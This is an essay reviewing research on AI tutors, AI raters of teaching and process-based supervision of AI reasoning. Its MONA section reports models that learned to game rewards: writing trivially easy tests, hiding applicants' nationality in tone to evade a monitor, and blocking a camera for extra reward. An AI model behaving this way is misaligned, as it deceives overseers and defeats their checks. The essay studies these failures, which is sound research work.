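Most tutoring trials measure learning without recording what the tutors did. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, a trial that recorded every message between tutors and students. Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests replies for a human tutor to send during a live text chat. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to see several possible responses, each based on a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor can send one, edit it or ignore them all.

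The researchers randomly gave the tool to about half of 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, a US company. The tutors worked with 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6, most of them Hispanic and all behind in their studies. At the end of a lesson, students took a short quiz, called an exit ticket, without the tutor's help. They passed it in 66 per cent of sessions when the tutor had the tool and in 62 per cent when the tutor didn't. Tutors used the tool in only 29 per cent of the sessions where it was available. If having the tool made no difference in sessions where tutors didn't use it, using it raised the pass rate by about 14 percentage points (4 ÷ 0.29).

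To measure the quality of the tutoring, Wang and colleagues trained software to recognize seven strategies in the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool were about 10 per cent more likely to ask students to explain their thinking, which the researchers count as a high-quality strategy, and about 10 per cent less likely to offer generic praise such as "That's a good try!"

These are small changes. Tutors sent about 58 messages per session, and only 3 per cent asked for an explanation, so a 10 per cent increase is one extra request in about every six sessions. Even if all of the increase came from sessions where tutors used the tool, it would be only about 0.6 extra requests in each. This alone is unlikely to have raised the pass rate by 14 points. The tool probably also helped in ways the software didn't count, for example by giving tutors clearer explanations. In interviews, tutors praised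 its explanations of difficult topics, such as the difference between the mean and the median. As with coaching for classroom teachers, learning improved more than the measured change in practice would suggest.

The trial also provides an unusual check on a tutoring rubric. Before the study, FEV Tutor had rated its tutors by scoring a random sample of their sessions on its own rubric. Among tutors without the tool, students of the lowest-rated third passed 56 per cent of exit tickets, compared with 62 per cent overall. If each third of tutors taught a similar number of sessions, students of the other two-thirds passed about 65 per cent, roughly 9 points more. The company matches students to whichever tutor is free, almost at random, so highly rated tutors didn't simply get easier students. The gap suggests that the rubric identified tutors whose students learned more within the lesson.

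With the tool, students of the lowest-rated tutors passed 65 per cent of the time, 9 points more than without it, which closed the gap. Other tutors' students improved less, but that difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Students' ratings of their tutors didn't change, but they averaged over 4.7 out of 5 without the tool, which left little room for improvement.

The researchers had planned to judge the tool by an end-of-year standardized mathematics test. They switched to exit tickets because the study lasted only about seven weeks and most students met tutors both with and without the tool. They found no significant effect on the test. They estimate that a full year with the tool would raise test scores by 0.024 SD, an effect that would take a trial of about 16,000 students to confirm. The estimate assumes that passing an extra exit ticket causes the higher test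 scores that go with it. But students who pass more tickets may be better at mathematics in ways their earlier scores don't capture, so the exit ticket is itself a proxy that needs checking.

### An AI tutor with human supervisors

In Tutor CoPilot, a human writes to the student with help from an AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of the reverse arrangement, in which LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message and an expert human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. The trial took place on Eedi, an online mathematics platform, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools.

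When students got a question wrong, some received a prewritten hint and others chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat session to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The same 17 tutors handled both kinds of session. They approved 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, often to remove an emoji.

| Success rate | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
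|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

A tutor can get a student to the right answer without teaching much that lasts, so the result of a tutoring trial depends heavily on which outcome it measures. On the second attempt at the same question, a human tutor beat a hint by 26 percentage points. On the next topic, where students had to apply what they had learned without help, the advantage was less than 5 points.

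On the next topic, LearnLM's students did 5.5 points better than students with a human tutor. The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the two could be equally good. The LearnLM Team estimated a 93.6 per cent probability that LearnLM was better. Tutors said they had learned new ways of asking questions from the AI. They may have used these in their own sessions, narrowing the difference.

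The tutors' approvals were a kind of process rating, but the trial can't show whether approval predicts learning. Students never saw the drafts that tutors rejected, so no one knows whether they would have learned less from those drafts. For the same reason, the results don't show how well LearnLM would teach on its own.

The edits do show a weakness in the usual idea of good tutoring. The researchers had instructed LearnLM to be Socratic, guiding students with questions instead of giving answers, and all five tutors they interviewed praised its questions. Yet 44 per cent of the edits were about pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. A rubric that gave points for each probing question would have rewarded messages that experienced tutors cut.

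### What pedagogy rubrics for AI tutors measure

Developers can't run a school trial each time they change an AI tutor, so they often score its messages with a rubric. The evaluation of *SLOW*, a system for planning a tutor's replies, is typical. Its rubric's overall score covers how useful the teaching is, whether the tone suits the student's feelings, and whether the tutor avoids overloading the student. *SLOW* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.78 between two human experts and a correlation of 0.72 between human and AI rankings. These figures are high compared with those for classroom observation, but they don't show whether students learn more from higher-scoring replies.

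*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) evaluates AI tutors that comment on students' computer programs, and adds a measure of what students do with the feedback. It scores each comment on eight aspects of teaching quality and calculates how often the tutor gets the desired rating. It also compares the student's program before and after the comment to see whether the student acted on it and made the suggested change correctly.

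This second measure can catch feedback that sounds wise but that students ignore. It still doesn't measure learning. If an AI tutor tells a student which line to replace, the student can make the change correctly and still be unable to write the next program alone. The gap between LearnLM's results on the repeated question and on the next topic shows that immediate success can be misleading.

*StudentBench* (2026) measures learning directly. Students took a test based on the GRE, an entrance exam for US graduate schools, before and after receiving AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second, so they couldn't coach students on the answers. The study found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring.

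In a separate part of the project, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise comparisons of lesson plans that different AI tutors had written for the same student. With both expert comparisons and student outcomes, researchers could properly test a pedagogy rubric by checking whether students gain most from the AI tutors whose plans experts prefer. They would need many AI tutors, because a correlation across five or six could easily arise by chance.

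### Conflicting results from AI tutors

The evidence on whether students learn more with an AI tutor is mixed, according to the LearnLM Team. The studies they cite as encouraging include one from Nigeria and a randomized trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They also cite Pardos and Bhandari (2024), who found that help written by ChatGPT produced the same gains in mathematics as help written by human tutors.

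The LearnLM Team cite a study of high school mathematics, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), as evidence that AI tutors without suitable teaching safeguards can leave students worse off. One possible reason is that students let the AI do work they would have learned from doing themselves.

These studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. They also compared AI with different alternatives, such as active learning in class or help written by human tutors, and an AI tutor could do better than one and worse than the other.

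Safeguards may explain at least part of the conflict. LearnLM's instructions ruled out giving away the answer, while a general-purpose chatbot may give it as soon as a student asks. A rubric could penalize messages that reveal the answer. But a rubric that scores only the messages can't measure how students use them, because a good explanation gets the same score whether or not students read it. To find out whether the messages themselves matter, researchers could randomly assign students in the same classes to AI tutors with high or low rubric scores, have both groups spend the same amount of time with them, and then test everyone without AI.

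## Using AI models as the raters

Schools can rarely observe a teacher more than a few times a year, because observers need training, regular checks on their scoring and time in the classroom. An AI model that reads transcripts could score every lesson. In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the manual for the preschool version of CLASS and 16 practice transcripts, then had it score 71 more. This took one night, not counting the time people spent typing up the transcripts. They also cite a pilot study in which AI models were 18 times as efficient as human observers, but that system recorded only whether each practice was present.

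Scoring every lesson would average out nearly all the noise from differences between lessons. A single model also applies the same standard to everyone, whereas some principals may be stricter than others.

But stable scores can still reward something irrelevant. A model might give higher scores to teachers who often say "because", whether or not their explanations make sense. Human observers have biases too, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out. If one model scores every lesson, the same bias affects every score.

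### Agreement with human observers

Most studies test an AI rater by comparing its scores with those of trained people. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality*, trained language models on experts' MQI scores for 7.5-minute segments of mathematics lessons. For the use of mathematical language, the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. The models did worse on items that need more interpretation, such as whether the teacher presented the mathematics clearly. On most items, experts gave high ratings to fewer than a tenth of the segments, so the models had few examples of excellent teaching to learn from.

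Agreement statistics can look acceptable even when a model distinguishes poorly between classrooms. Fong and colleagues compared GPT-5 with trained human raters in Hong Kong kindergartens and reported a weighted kappa of 0.68. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, and CLASS researchers have accepted values of 0.60. But on each of the ten CLASS dimensions taken separately, GPT-5's scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.03 to 0.44, and only four of the correlations were statistically significant.

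The likely reason is that the kappa covers all ten dimensions together, and some dimensions get high scores in almost every classroom. On the seven-point scale, human raters averaged 7.0 for the absence of negativity and 2.4 for developing concepts, while GPT-5 averaged 5.9 and 2.8. A rater who knew only these typical levels could reach a respectable kappa without telling good classrooms from poor ones. Fong and colleagues consider this agreement sufficient for monitoring a school system or giving teachers feedback. The correlations make that doubtful for most dimensions, since useful feedback depends on recognizing which lessons were better.

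Models built for the task can do much better. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) trained small models on expert ratings of lessons from the NCTE study, which was also the source of the MQI experiment with randomly assigned classes. The experts had given 779,107 ratings on 25 items from MQI and CLASS. Three of the five models reached human-level agreement, with correlations above 0.65 on CLASS and above the average correlation between human raters on MQI.

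### Comparing AI scores with what students learned

A model's scores can match the experts' and still be a poor guide to how much students learn. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) tested this by asking 16 general-purpose language models to score transcript segments from the NCTE lessons, all fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics, on seven items from MQI and CLASS. Each model received three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, one with more detail from the rubric, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This produced 103,148 scores. The main analysis compared the scores on four of the items with those of experts who had watched the videos and with the teachers' value-added.

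The comparison used Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order in which two measures place things. Take two lessons, A and B, and suppose a model rates A higher for how the teacher deals with students' errors. If A's teacher also has higher value-added, the two measures agree about the pair. If B's teacher does, they disagree. When there are no ties:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

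A tau of 0.10 means the measures agree on 55 per cent of pairs and disagree on 45 per cent. A tau of 0 is no better than a coin toss, and a negative tau means the model more often gives the higher score to the lesson whose teacher adds less. Tau suits rubric scores because one rater's 3 may not mean the same as another's.

The models agreed more with one another than with the experts. Their scores for different items were also more strongly correlated than the experts' scores were. Hardy and Kim infer that the models rely on a shared general impression of good teaching and don't separate the skills the rubric lists.

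This impression was a poor guide to learning. Experts' scores correlated weakly with value-added, with taus between 0.03 and 0.14 after correcting for noise in value-added. For dealing with students' errors, the median model had a tau of about −0.15. Models that agreed more closely with the experts tracked learning no better, and in many cases worse. Versions designed to reason at length before answering were not measurably better at matching the experts or at tracking learning.

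Hardy and Kim repeated the analysis after adjusting value-added for differences between classes, schools and teachers. The table shows the models' average tau from that analysis next to the experts' tau from an earlier check without those adjustments. Both columns show the direction of each link, but the sizes of the links aren't directly comparable between columns.

| Rubric item | Experts, unadjusted | AI models, adjusted |
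|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management (CLASS) | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Instructional dialogue (CLASS) | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Precise mathematical language (MQI) | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Dealing with students' errors (MQI) | 0.02 | −0.23 |

The other three items also had negative averages, from −0.12 to −0.21.

### Why more AI raters may not help

Schools can improve human ratings by adding observers, so Hardy and Kim tried combining models. One method gave more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge. This lowered the median tau for dealing with students' errors from about −0.15 to −0.28. The other method counted only segments that every model in a group scored the same. For behaviour management, those scores had a tau below −0.2.

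Averaging can make a negative link stronger because it reduces each model's random errors and keeps what the models share. If three models each correlated at −0.15 with learning and at 0.5 with one another, their average would correlate at −0.18 with learning. The drop that Hardy and Kim report is larger than this, so the weights may also have been higher for models that ranked teachers badly.

AI raters make many of the same mistakes on other tasks too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges, which are models that assess other models' work. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

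effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

Here k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. With r at 0.21, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than five independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one AI system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an even lower estimate in its title.

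Very different kinds of models can fail on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster decision models. One decision model made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them. Those cases may have been hard for any judge. A fairer test used all 92 errors that another decision model made on HealthBench, a set of health conversations scored with rubrics. Language models repeated 56 per cent of the wrong verdicts, about twice the 28 per cent expected if the errors were independent.

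Shared errors also distort comparisons between the models being judged. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an AI judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect is strongest for models from the judge's own company.

A district should therefore not use one AI model to audit another, because the audit would count any bias they share as reliability.

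Changing the model or the wording of the prompt may not help much either. In Hardy and Kim's breakdown of the mismatch between AI scores and value-added, the choice of model alone accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in error and the choice of prompt for 2 per cent. Hardy and Kim estimate that these choices reliably account for 15 per cent of the variation. The share rises to about half if it includes every case in which a model or prompt did better on particular segments, but such an advantage may not carry over to the next lesson.

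They conclude that much of the error arises because companies train their models on similar text. The breakdown of the variation gives this limited support, since only about 15 per cent came from the items and segments in a way that was common to all the models and prompts. Part of that common error must also be noise in value-added itself, which is the same whichever model does the scoring.

### How much the negative results prove

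Hardy and Kim set a few minutes of classroom talk against a year of test gains, so even a perfect rater would get a low tau. The MET figures give a rough idea of how low. With unlimited raters, one lesson scored on MQI would have a reliability of 14 ÷ (14 + 26), or 0.35. Noise-free MQI scores correlate at about 0.36 with underlying value-added, so scores from one perfectly rated lesson would correlate at:

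0.36 × √0.35 = 0.21

Assuming a normal distribution, this corresponds to a tau of about 0.14, so a perfect rater would put 57 per cent of pairs in the right order. The figure would probably be lower for a single item scored on a short segment. A model with a tau of 0.05 might therefore be doing fairly well.

Random noise pulls a correlation towards zero and turns a positive one negative only by chance, which is a serious possibility here. The 103,148 scores work out at only about 300 segments per item, so a model's tau could be off by 0.04 in either direction, and by more after the correction for noise. The 16 models are not 16 separate tests, because they all scored the same segments. If the sample happened to include several talkative teachers with low value-added, every model that gave talkative teachers higher scores would have been wrong in the same direction.

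The adjusted figures have another weakness. Hardy and Kim adjusted value-added for the teacher's knowledge of mathematics, among other things. If that knowledge helps a teacher explain ideas well, the adjustment removes part of what a good rater should detect. The negative results also appeared without the adjustments, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The task was also harder for the models than for the experts. The models read transcripts, while the experts watched videos and had passed a certification test. Most of the models' information about the rubric came from a few lines in the prompt. Hardy and Kim therefore limit their conclusion to simple prompting. Many of the models are also old now. They include versions from the GPT-3.5 generation as well as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Fong and colleagues used a newer model and gave it more training, but they had no data on what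 the children learned. We don't yet know whether ratings from today's much stronger models track learning better.

Hardy's results with small models suggest that transcripts contain useful information about learning. Hardy compared the models' scores with value-added using canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combination of the 25 items that best matches value-added. This match generally improved as training brought the models' scores closer to the experts'. But because the weights were fitted to these value-added figures, the same combination would probably do less well with new teachers.

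On some single items, though, the models' scores tracked value-added better partway through training than at the end, even as agreement with the experts kept improving. Hardy suggests that the models first learned what good teaching has in common across items and later learned to copy the experts' distinctions between particular skills. Some of those distinctions may be noise or unrelated to student learning. A developer who stops training only when agreement with the experts peaks may therefore end up with a worse predictor of student learning on some items.

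### Validating the rater is not validating the rubric

High agreement with experts shows that a model can rate teaching in their place, but not that the rubric describes teaching that helps students learn. The experts might all be correctly applying a mistaken rubric.

Agreement with experts doesn't even guarantee that a model's scores have the same link with learning as theirs. Let a be the model's correlation with the experts and b the experts' correlation with learning. The model's own correlation with learning can then lie anywhere in this range:

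a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

If a model's scores correlate at 0.65 with experts' scores, about the level that Hardy's models reached on CLASS, and the experts' scores correlate at 0.2 with learning, the model's correlation with learning could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.87. The range is this wide because the part of the model's scores that doesn't match the experts' could be related to learning either positively or negatively. A positive correlation with learning would be certain only if the model correlated with the experts at more than 0.98, and no trained observer comes close to that level.

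Developers therefore need to compare an AI rater's scores directly with student learning, preferably using the gains of a different class from the one in the transcript. The NCTE transcripts, expert scores and value-added figures are public, so developers could run this test on each new model. They would have to hold out some teachers' data for a final check, because anyone who tries enough prompts on the same 300 segments will eventually find one that seems to predict learning.

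## Judging the steps of an AI's reasoning

Schools score teaching because learning takes so long to measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made a similar case for AI in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written for Ought, which was then building the AI research assistant Elicit. They gave two reasons to prefer process-based supervision.

Judging the steps of an AI's reasoning can work even where nobody can measure the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, an AI advising someone on iron supplements could search for trials, discard those with a high risk of bias or very different patients, and combine the rest. A supervisor can check each step without learning whether the supplements helped. Outcome-based supervision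 tends to make AI better at holding attention than at long-range planning, because data on whether people keep watching a video are plentiful, while data on the results of 30-year forecasts barely exist.

The second reason is safety. Training a system on results rewards anything that raises the measured result, including methods nobody approved. If tampering with a sensor is easier than doing the work, training will eventually favour tampering. If a supervisor scores the steps instead of the result, tampering is rewarded only when it looks like a good step.

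When an AI is trained on judgments of its steps, its work can get no better than the judge can recognize. Engineers can train an AI to lay out computer chips by measuring each chip's area and power use, but scoring every design decision would take detailed expert knowledge. If the experts are wrong about which decisions help, the AI learns their mistake, just as a coach may drill a teacher in a practice that accompanies good results without causing them. Ought also expected strong pressure to train on results, because doing so nearly always improves the metric developers track.

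### How a process reward model works

Most research on process-based supervision uses mathematics problems, which language models usually solve by writing out their reasoning. A process reward model is a second model that scores each step of that reasoning.

1. A language model writes many solutions to problems with known answers.
2. People read each solution and mark the first step that contains a mistake.
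3. The steps before the mistake count as correct, and the marked step counts as incorrect.
4. The reward model learns to predict these labels. For each step of a new solution, it then gives the probability that the step is correct.

An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether each solution reached the right final answer.

Suppose a cook has four boxes of six eggs and uses a third of the eggs. How many are left? The table shows two solutions, with invented scores like those a good process reward model might give.

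| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 6 = 24 eggs | 0.99 | 4 × 6 = 24 eggs | 0.99 |
| 2 | 24 ÷ 3 = 8 used | 0.98 | 24 ÷ 3 = 6 used | 0.04 |
| 3 | 24 − 8 = 16 left | 0.97 | 24 − 6 = 16 left | 0.03 |
| Product | | 0.94 | | 0.001 |

Both solutions reach the right answer, so checking only the answer would give both full marks, even though solution B contains two mistakes that cancel out. Multiplying the step scores gives a score for the whole solution, and B's is close to zero. Multiplication also penalizes length, since a correct solution with 20 steps scored at 0.97 each would get only 0.54. Some developers use the lowest step score instead.

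Developers can use the scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, to choose each next step from several candidates, or to reward the model in training. But the labels record only whether a step is correct, so a true but pointless step can get a high score.

### The first comparisons with outcome feedback

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using primary-school word problems. They trained one version of a language model on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind a sample of the right answers.

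| Training | Method of selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process feedback made little difference to how often the model got the right answer, but it greatly reduced faulty reasoning behind right answers. In one such case, the model correctly worked out that a man needed 12 face masks for two days, but its reasoning included "there are 2 days in a day".

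The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise because the raters often disagreed when judging steps, even in primary-school mathematics. For the model in the first row, the rate was 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

The outcome reward model reduced faulty reasoning almost as much as the process reward model did, although it was trained on outcome labels and not on labels for individual steps. Its scores for steps agreed with people's judgements of those steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the outcome labels only 77 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other areas, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant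 that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

Six months later, researchers at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. For each test problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one. The process reward model picked one with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for an outcome reward model and 69.6 per cent for a majority vote. Its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On more than 200 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 per cent, respectively.

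The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the type of feedback might not explain the gap. The researchers therefore used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, varying only the feedback. Process feedback worked better at every amount of data. They also found that a little process feedback gave results similar to a lot of outcome feedback, which could explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers.

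In this test, the reward model only chose among finished solutions. The test therefore showed that step scores predict right answers, but it did not show that training a model to raise its step scores makes it solve more problems. The earlier study had tried such training. Among models that had first learned from human solutions, training against either kind of reward model cut wrong final answers by a similar amount, from 14.1 to 12.9 per cent with the process reward model and from 14.8 to 12.7 per cent with the outcome reward model.

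### Training on answers takes the lead

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on results. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from DeepSeek's report, the first version learned from simple rules that checked the accuracy and format of its answers. The company had tried process reward models early in the project and considered them a failure for three reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and using a model to score the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". Reward hacking means that the AI being trained finds ways to score well without doing what its developers want.

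Rules like these work only when a question has a checkable answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used a reward model trained on ranked responses for 66,000 general questions, including creative writing and role play. It also suggests that the first version's raw reasoning may have potential beyond the limits of human assumptions. A human judge might mark such reasoning down.

OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its reasoning models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the company is believed to combine process and outcome rewards, an inference based partly on OpenAI's published research.

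Having people label each step is expensive, so many developers infer the labels from outcomes. They have a language model complete a partial solution several times, and count its last step as correct if any completion reaches the right answer. But a capable model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can fail after a correct step, so the label partly measures the model's chance of later success as well as whether the step is right.

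*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used two tests to compare process reward models trained on three kinds of label. In ProcessBench, a model must identify the first faulty step in a solution or mark the solution as having none. The F1 score for this test runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model does well on both faulty and correct solutions. In the other test, the model picks the best of eight solutions.

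| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Finding the faulty step (F1) | Right answer picked from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| An AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Outcomes of completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The three reward models ranked in the opposite order on the two tests. The one that was best at finding mistakes was slightly worse at picking right answers, and none of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2 per cent. A developer who tested only how well the models picked answers would therefore have kept the one that was worst at finding mistakes in reasoning.

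Selecting reward models this way may have led some of them to score outcomes rather than reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the published models they examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 per cent of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence on a solution's total, so these models were mostly scoring answers. When a solution had a right answer but faulty reasoning, every process reward model they tested from other developers located the error less than half the time.

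To improve the labels, the researchers kept only solutions where an AI judge and the completions agreed on the location of the first error, which removed about 60 per cent of the data. Their larger model, trained on what remained, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and picked the right answer from eight solutions 69.3 per cent of the time, 0.4 points more often than an outcome reward model of the same size. The gap in OpenAI's study was almost 6 points, but its models had far more solutions to choose from.

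By 2026, small models had become much better at finding errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.2 on ProcessBench for a model about one-eighteenth the size of Zhang and colleagues' larger one. The smaller model learned from only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole. It writes a verdict on each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on whether that prediction is correct. Checking the steps carefully improves the prediction, so training reinforces careful checking. The model beat every trained process reward model in the comparison but not o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

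Two other projects get their labels from different sources. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines scarce step labels with plentiful outcome labels and allows for later steps that repair an earlier mistake. *LeanPRM* (2026) covers open-ended proofs, which have no final answer to check. It takes step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, and uses them to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language.

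All of these methods need a way to check whether mathematics is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. Process labels made this way partly reflect the outcome, so a system trained on them can again be rewarded for using methods nobody approved.

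### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a stricter form of process-based supervision that excludes such labels. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the usual way of training an AI on rewards, an early action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. With MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

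ordinary value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer looks ahead and approves an action if it seems likely to help. Approval must never depend on what the action led to, so the AI gains nothing from preparing a trick that would benefit it later. The AI can still learn long plans, but only when the overseer can see the point of each step.

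The Google DeepMind researchers tested this in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge rewarded tests that were valid and correct but ignored whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better programs, although both models received the same feedback.

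In the second environment, a model rewrote simulated loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the same income and expenses neutrally for a Welsh teacher and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor didn't detect this, and the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary model still hid nationality in its tone, so the penalty can't have been what taught it to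 do this.

The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this. Agents trained to consider many future steps learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward, but the MONA agent did not.

A further experiment with the loan task made approval depend on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model finished each task, and its result served as the approval for the first step. The hidden signals returned because the copy also responded to the tone of the summary. A skilled overseer can cause the same problem by predicting the reward too well. Suppose the overseer consults a prediction market, where people bet on results. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high reward and bid up the plan without mentioning the signal.

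MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. A human overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still notice and correct most cheating.

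Performance suffers most when approval is a poor guide to results. In the grid experiment, the MONA agent did the task less consistently as the researchers added random errors to the approval. Its performance recovered when it could consider a few more future steps. It did not cheat at moderate settings, but when it could look further ahead, it began blocking the camera.

A rough calculation shows how much a weak judge gives up. Suppose training favours the best of ten possible actions, and their usefulness follows a bell curve. The most useful of the ten will be 1.54 SDs above the average action, but the one with the highest approval will on average be less useful:

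expected gain = 1.54 × correlation between approval and usefulness

In MET mathematics, FFT scores had a correlation of 0.19 with underlying value-added. If approval correlated as strongly with usefulness, the gain would be 0.29 SD, about a fifth of what a perfect judge would achieve. This also assumes that the AI hasn't learned to propose actions that merely look good.

### Why mathematics is easier to check than teaching

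A mathematics answer is available at once, and a computer can compare it with the correct one with very little computation. The result has almost no noise, although an answer can be right by luck. OpenAI's researchers checked 1,860 solutions to each problem. MET's 2012 analysis covered 1,333 teachers, and its researchers had to wait a school year for much noisier results.

AI researchers can also test causation more easily than school districts can, because they can train copies of one model on the same solutions and change only the feedback. In addition, a step in a calculation is either valid or not, while a teacher's open-ended question may not help students learn even if a rubric rewards it.

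Most work that needs process-based supervision is more like teaching in these respects. For example, nobody can check an AI's analysis of a drug's side effects against 1,860 known results before relying on it. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that the belief that process reward models are better than outcome reward models rests mainly on evidence from mathematics and similar subjects. The paper compared the two across 14 domains, and the results went against that belief.

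Developers could look for tasks that resemble the ones they care about but produce results sooner. For example, they could score the reasoning behind forecasts for next month and check whether higher-scoring reasoning produced better forecasts. Even a strong correlation would leave some doubt about 30-year forecasts, because reasoning that works well for next month may miss slow changes that matter over decades.

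## Training an AI on rubric scores

Most requests to an AI system, such as a question about a patient's treatment, have no final answer that a computer can check. Many developers train models on such requests with rubric rewards. Each question comes with a list of criteria, and each criterion has a weight. An AI judge reads the model's response and decides, yes or no, whether it meets each one. The reward runs from 0 to 1:

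reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

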